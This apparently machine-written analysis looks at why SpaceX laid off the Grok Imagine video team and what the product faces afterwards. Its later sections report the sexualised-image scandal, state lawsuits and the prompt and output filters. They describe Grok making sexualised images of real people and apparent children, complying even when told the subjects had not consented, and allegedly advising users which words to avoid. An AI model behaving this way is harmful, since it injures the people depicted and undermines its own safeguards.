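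But a preference for coding doesn't explain why SpaceX laid people off instead of moving them, as it had moved the Tesla engineers. People who have trained a video model know how to prepare huge datasets and keep thousands of chips working together, and both skills are useful for a coding model. SpaceX may have had enough such people after buying Cursor, or Nicolls may have judged that retraining video specialists would take too long. The memo's phrase "structure and resources" fits either explanation.

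Saving on wages was probably not the main reason for the layoffs. If each of the 60 employees cost the company $1 million a year, including shares, the total would be $60 million. Google's contract would bring in that much in a year from about 600 of the 110,000 GPUs it ordered. The total is also less than 1 per cent of the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter alone. The layoffs would save much more if they also ended the training of new video models.

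### Did SpaceX want to rent out the chips?

By November, SpaceX was earning billions from renting out computing power, and Musk judged projects by revenue per GPU. He may have closed the team to rent out its chips, though these facts don't prove it.

There is good evidence that renting out computing capacity changed how SpaceX treated its own projects. IT之家 reports that xAI had used less than half the capacity of its first data centre in 2025. Several executives proposed renting out the rest, but Musk refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026. After the company's listing, he also focused more on ways to charge Grok's users. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar Research, said SpaceX earned far more from renting out servers than from Grok, and might do better in the short term by renting them out than by running its own AI products on them.

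No report shows that Imagine's chips went to outside customers. They could equally have gone to Grok's coding model, or stayed where they were. The layoffs could have freed the chips used for training and experiments, but not the ones that make clips for users, which are needed for as long as the service is open.

If SpaceX had mainly wanted to free as many chips as possible, it could have closed Imagine. OpenAI closed Sora and gave up its revenue, but kept the researchers and their knowledge, and moved them to simulating the world for robots. SpaceX kept Imagine running, which preserved its revenue at least for a time, and let most of the developers go.

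In March, Musk defended his investment in video by citing a positive gross margin. That claim also helps explain why a company would keep selling a product after giving up on improving it. If users paid more than it cost to serve them, closing the service would lose money, while ending development would save money. Closing it could still make financial sense if someone would pay more to rent the serving chips than users pay for clips.

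Renting out GPUs probably contributed to the layoffs indirectly. Any idle or unprofitable GPU could earn rent instead, which made projects like Imagine harder to justify. Showing a direct link would require SpaceX's records of how many GPUs the team had in October and who was using them in December.

### Competition from ByteDance and others

Another possibility is that SpaceX gave up because it couldn't keep pace with rivals such as ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Outside voters had preferred Video 1.5 to ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in June, but ByteDance then released Seedance 2.5, and SpaceX released no new video model in the autumn. Imagine was losing by the standard Musk had set in February, when he said the fastest company would lead.

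Imagine was still second for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis in late July, which doesn't suggest a product in such trouble that SpaceX had to abandon it. OpenAI, one of its best-known competitors, was also leaving the market. But competition could still have made video too expensive, because rankings only measure finished models. To stay near the top, SpaceX would have needed to train a successor, then another soon after, and each time give up the rent it could have earned on those chips.

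Falling behind doesn't by itself explain why SpaceX would leave a market. By Musk's own account the company was behind in coding too, and there he spent $60 billion to catch up. Falling behind explains leaving only if the company also judged that the market wasn't worth the cost of catching up, so this explanation also depends on the preference for coding. There is also no evidence that Musk or Nicolls had Seedance in mind when they decided, or that Imagine had lost many customers to it. Such evidence would make competition a much stronger explanation.

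### Was SpaceX starting again with new people?

Around the time of the layoffs, the company advertised a job in multimodal understanding. This suggests a fourth explanation, that Musk wanted a new team rather than less work on images and video. He had already announced a rebuilding of xAI in March, so another would be in character.

Understanding images is a different task from generating them, though. A typical understanding model divides a picture into small patches, turns each into numbers and passes them with the user's question to a language model, which answers in text. Engineers can often test that answer against a known correct one, such as the total on a receipt, whereas the quality of a generated clip is largely a matter of taste. Understanding also usually needs much less computation per request, because the system reads the picture once and then writes its answer, while a video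 generator makes dozens of passes over hundreds of frames.

Coding tools and agents need multimodal understanding. A programmer may paste in a screenshot of a web page with a misplaced button and ask for a correction. An agent booking a flight may have to read a page designed for people, find the right box and check the date. SpaceX could therefore want specialists in this area for the products it was favouring, without planning to develop Imagine further.

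If the layoffs covered the whole multimodal team, as QbitAI reports, they may have included people who worked on Grok's ability to read images. SpaceX would then need to replace them, and the advertisement could be part of rebuilding that ability rather than image generation. If the layoffs covered only the Imagine team, the advertisement may be ordinary hiring by a different group.

A single job advertisement is weak evidence either way. Companies often write advertisements weeks before posting them and leave them up after plans change, and this one doesn't show how many people SpaceX meant to hire. Several openings for engineers to train a new video generator would be much better evidence that SpaceX intended to start again.

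## The product after the layoffs

Imagine stayed open to users after SpaceX laid off most of the product's team in November. 界面 reported that a few employees kept it running and that its future was highly uncertain without a team to develop it.

On 14 November, the day after the layoffs became public, Imagine's account on X announced that people could now create images and videos inside Grok. Grok's account said the company was bringing more of its AI products together in one place, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). People could already reach Imagine through Grok's website and app, but the change brought it into the chat, so someone discussing an idea with Grok can turn it into a picture or a clip without switching tools.

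The company announced no new model, prices or usage limits with the move. TecStudio pointed out that it also gave no notice that the separate Imagine service would close. The company may have been moving users into Grok before closing that service, or it may only have wanted a simpler app. Grok's mention of other products favours the second explanation. The timing doesn't tie the move to the layoffs either, because engineers had probably been working on it for weeks. Still, with the tools inside Grok, SpaceX could later drop the separate service, or replace the model behind it, with little disruption.

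Developers saw little change. At the end of November, xAI's developer site still offered Video 1.5 at its summer prices. Developers can send the model ten requests a second, up from one during the June preview. Building a product on Imagine is still risky because SpaceX could withdraw the model. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice before closing the Sora API, but SpaceX may give less.

### What a few people can keep going

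A finished video model is a large file of numbers that doesn't change with use, so its clips will be as good next year as they are today if someone maintains the machines and software around it. A few engineers can replace faulty servers, add GPUs when demand rises, install security updates and investigate complaints. The Imagine crew also has help from other SpaceX employees, who already run the data centres, the Grok apps and the payment system.

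They can also make small improvements without training anything. One person can write a new template in an afternoon. The Grok chatbot helps users write their prompts, so improving it could lead to better clips from the same video model.

Training a successor takes far more people. Engineers have to collect millions of clips, remove the bad ones and attach accurate descriptions to the rest. They test new designs on small models first, because a mistake in a large one can waste weeks of computing. During the main training run, thousands of chips have to work together, and some will fail. Afterwards, the team has human raters compare versions of the model, and builds a faster version that is cheap enough to offer to the public. Imagine's original team reportedly built its first competitive model in about three months, but it had specialists in each of these jobs and Musk's personal attention.

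SpaceX has cheaper options in between. A small team might fine-tune Video 1.5, training it further on a few thousand well-chosen clips to correct a particular fault, such as poor lip movements. SpaceX could also license another company's model and offer it under the Imagine name. Either option might keep customers for a while but wouldn't put SpaceX back among the leaders in video research.

### Standing still among rivals

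Imagine's last well-documented rankings are from the summer. Video 1.5 ranked second in late July, and DoNews' *SpaceXAI发布Imagine Image 2.0模型，上线Grok平台* (2026) reports that Image 2.0 ranked second in early August. These rankings are poor guides to Imagine's position in December, especially for video, where ByteDance has since released Seedance 2.5.

A model that nobody improves will fall in such a ranking even if its clips stay just as good. Suppose Imagine starts level with its best rival, and the rival gains 50 points every three months. By the Elo formula, viewers would choose Imagine's clip 43 per cent of the time after three months, 36 per cent after six and 24 per cent after a year.

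Grok Imagine could still keep many customers. Someone making a joke for friends may not need the best model, and SpaceX could cut the price now that it has few developers to pay. xAI also offers an older video model at half the price of Video 1.5 for 720p clips. But the company has little reason to charge less than it could earn by renting out the same chips.

OpenAI may also return to the market. Press reports in October described a plan to revive Sora. OpenAI kept its video researchers, so it could restart development much more easily than SpaceX could.

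### The sexualised images

The remaining staff also inherited a legal problem from the previous winter. X users could tag Grok in a reply to someone else's photo and ask it to alter the image, and many asked for sexualised versions of real people. Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

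The second estimate implies that about 100 images in the sample appeared to show sexualised children. With so few images, chance could make the estimate about 20 per cent too high or too low, but even the lower figure would be more than 18,000. The researchers' judgements about which pictures were sexualised and who looked under age add more uncertainty than chance does.

In January Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok and put the number at "literally zero". The Express Tribune reports the denial in *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), whose headline leaves out the "New" in New Mexico. The denial doesn't directly contradict the estimate or answer most of the criticism, because an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

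On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that month, citing state laws on sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). On 23 January, a bipartisan group of 33 attorneys general demanded further action, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026).

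The January measures didn't solve the problem. Reuters found in February that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users warned it that the subjects hadn't consented (Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026)). Because journalists tried the tool, this is stronger evidence than an allegation in a lawsuit, though it doesn't show how Grok behaves now.

### The lawsuits

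Baltimore sued xAI on 24 March, the day before Musk's "doubling down" post. Stempel (2026) reported in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’* that it was the largest city to do so. States filed their first lawsuits in November, less than two weeks after news of the layoffs.

| Plaintiff | Filed or announced | Against | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 24 March | xAI | Grok illegally makes explicit images of people without their consent, including children |
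| Virginia | 23 November | SpaceX's AI unit | The company misled consumers about safety and profited from the images |
| Oregon | 23 November | SpaceX, its AI unit and X | The companies misrepresented Grok's safeguards and hid known risks |
| New Mexico | 1 December | Musk and five companies, including SpaceX, xAI and X | The defendants ignored warnings and exploited children's data |

No court has ruled on the states' allegations, and some rest on more evidence than others. Virginia's investigators tested Grok themselves and, according to the state, found that it moderated images inconsistently and advised users which words to avoid. New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the company. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) noted that the state's press release didn't give dates for the warnings. A warning before Grok offered the feature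 would be much more damaging than one after the scandal began.

Oregon also cites a rise in reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to a national reporting centre, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the total covers both companies and all kinds of suspected exploitation, and it would also rise if the companies became better at finding such material.

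In a statement on the day Virginia and Oregon sued, SpaceX blamed users, saying that people who tried to make this material with Imagine had deliberately broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It added that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when people misused Imagine earlier in the year. Blaming users may be a fair defence for some of the worst images, but it doesn't fit the February tests well, because a user who tells Grok that the subject hasn't consented isn't circumventing anything. It also doesn't fully answer the states, which accuse SpaceX of selling an unsafe product and misleading customers about it.

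New Mexico's lawsuit names Musk personally. The 83-page complaint also accuses the companies of attracting children under 13 without effective age checks (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). As of 3 December, Bot Mutiny had found no response to the lawsuit from Musk or the companies.

The state wants $5,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, so the total could depend mostly on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 100 images, the penalty would be $500,000, which SpaceX's AI segment took in about every nine minutes in the third quarter. The penalty would be $500 million if the court counted one for each of 100,000 misled users.

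New Mexico also wants the companies to give up the profits they made from the alleged conduct. To calculate those profits, its lawyers would need to see the image tools' revenue and running costs. The case could therefore produce the kind of accounts that were missing from Musk's March claim about gross margin, although a settlement might keep them private.

SpaceX also faces more than a dozen lawsuits from individuals, and is suing at least two people it accuses of misusing Grok. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. The company argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't breach anyone's right to privacy, according to Claims Journal. But many people may mistake a realistic fake for a real image, and the victim may suffer even if everyone knows it is fake.

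### Who looks after the safeguards?

In the same November statement, SpaceX said that one set of classifiers, programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden, checks every prompt before Imagine makes a picture, and another set checks every result. The company added that it keeps "testing and adjusting those protections as these abusers change tactics", Silverman reported.

The second check is valuable because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a forbidden picture. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for forbidden material, at January's rate of 41.5 million videos a day. If the first filter misses 1 per cent of those requests, 415 get through each day. A second filter that also misses 1 per cent, for unrelated reasons, would reduce that to about four. If the same trick works on both filters, far more could get through.

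Strict filters also block harmless requests. If they rejected 1 per cent of those requests, they would stop about 415,000 videos a day. Someone has to decide how strict the filters should be and review complaints about both harmless videos that were blocked and harmful ones that were not.

Maintaining the filters is harder for a very small team than maintaining the video model. The model keeps its quality if nobody changes it, but a filter becomes less effective as users find and share new ways around it. SpaceX's own description implies that the filters need constant maintenance.

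The company didn't say who does that maintenance. It may be X's safety team, which posted the statement, in which case the layoffs may have changed little. But if Imagine's own engineers built and tested the filters, SpaceX may have dismissed the people who best understood how users could trick the model. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico are asking for court orders as well as money. If a judge requires better filters or age checks, SpaceX will need engineers to build them, even if it never trains another video model.
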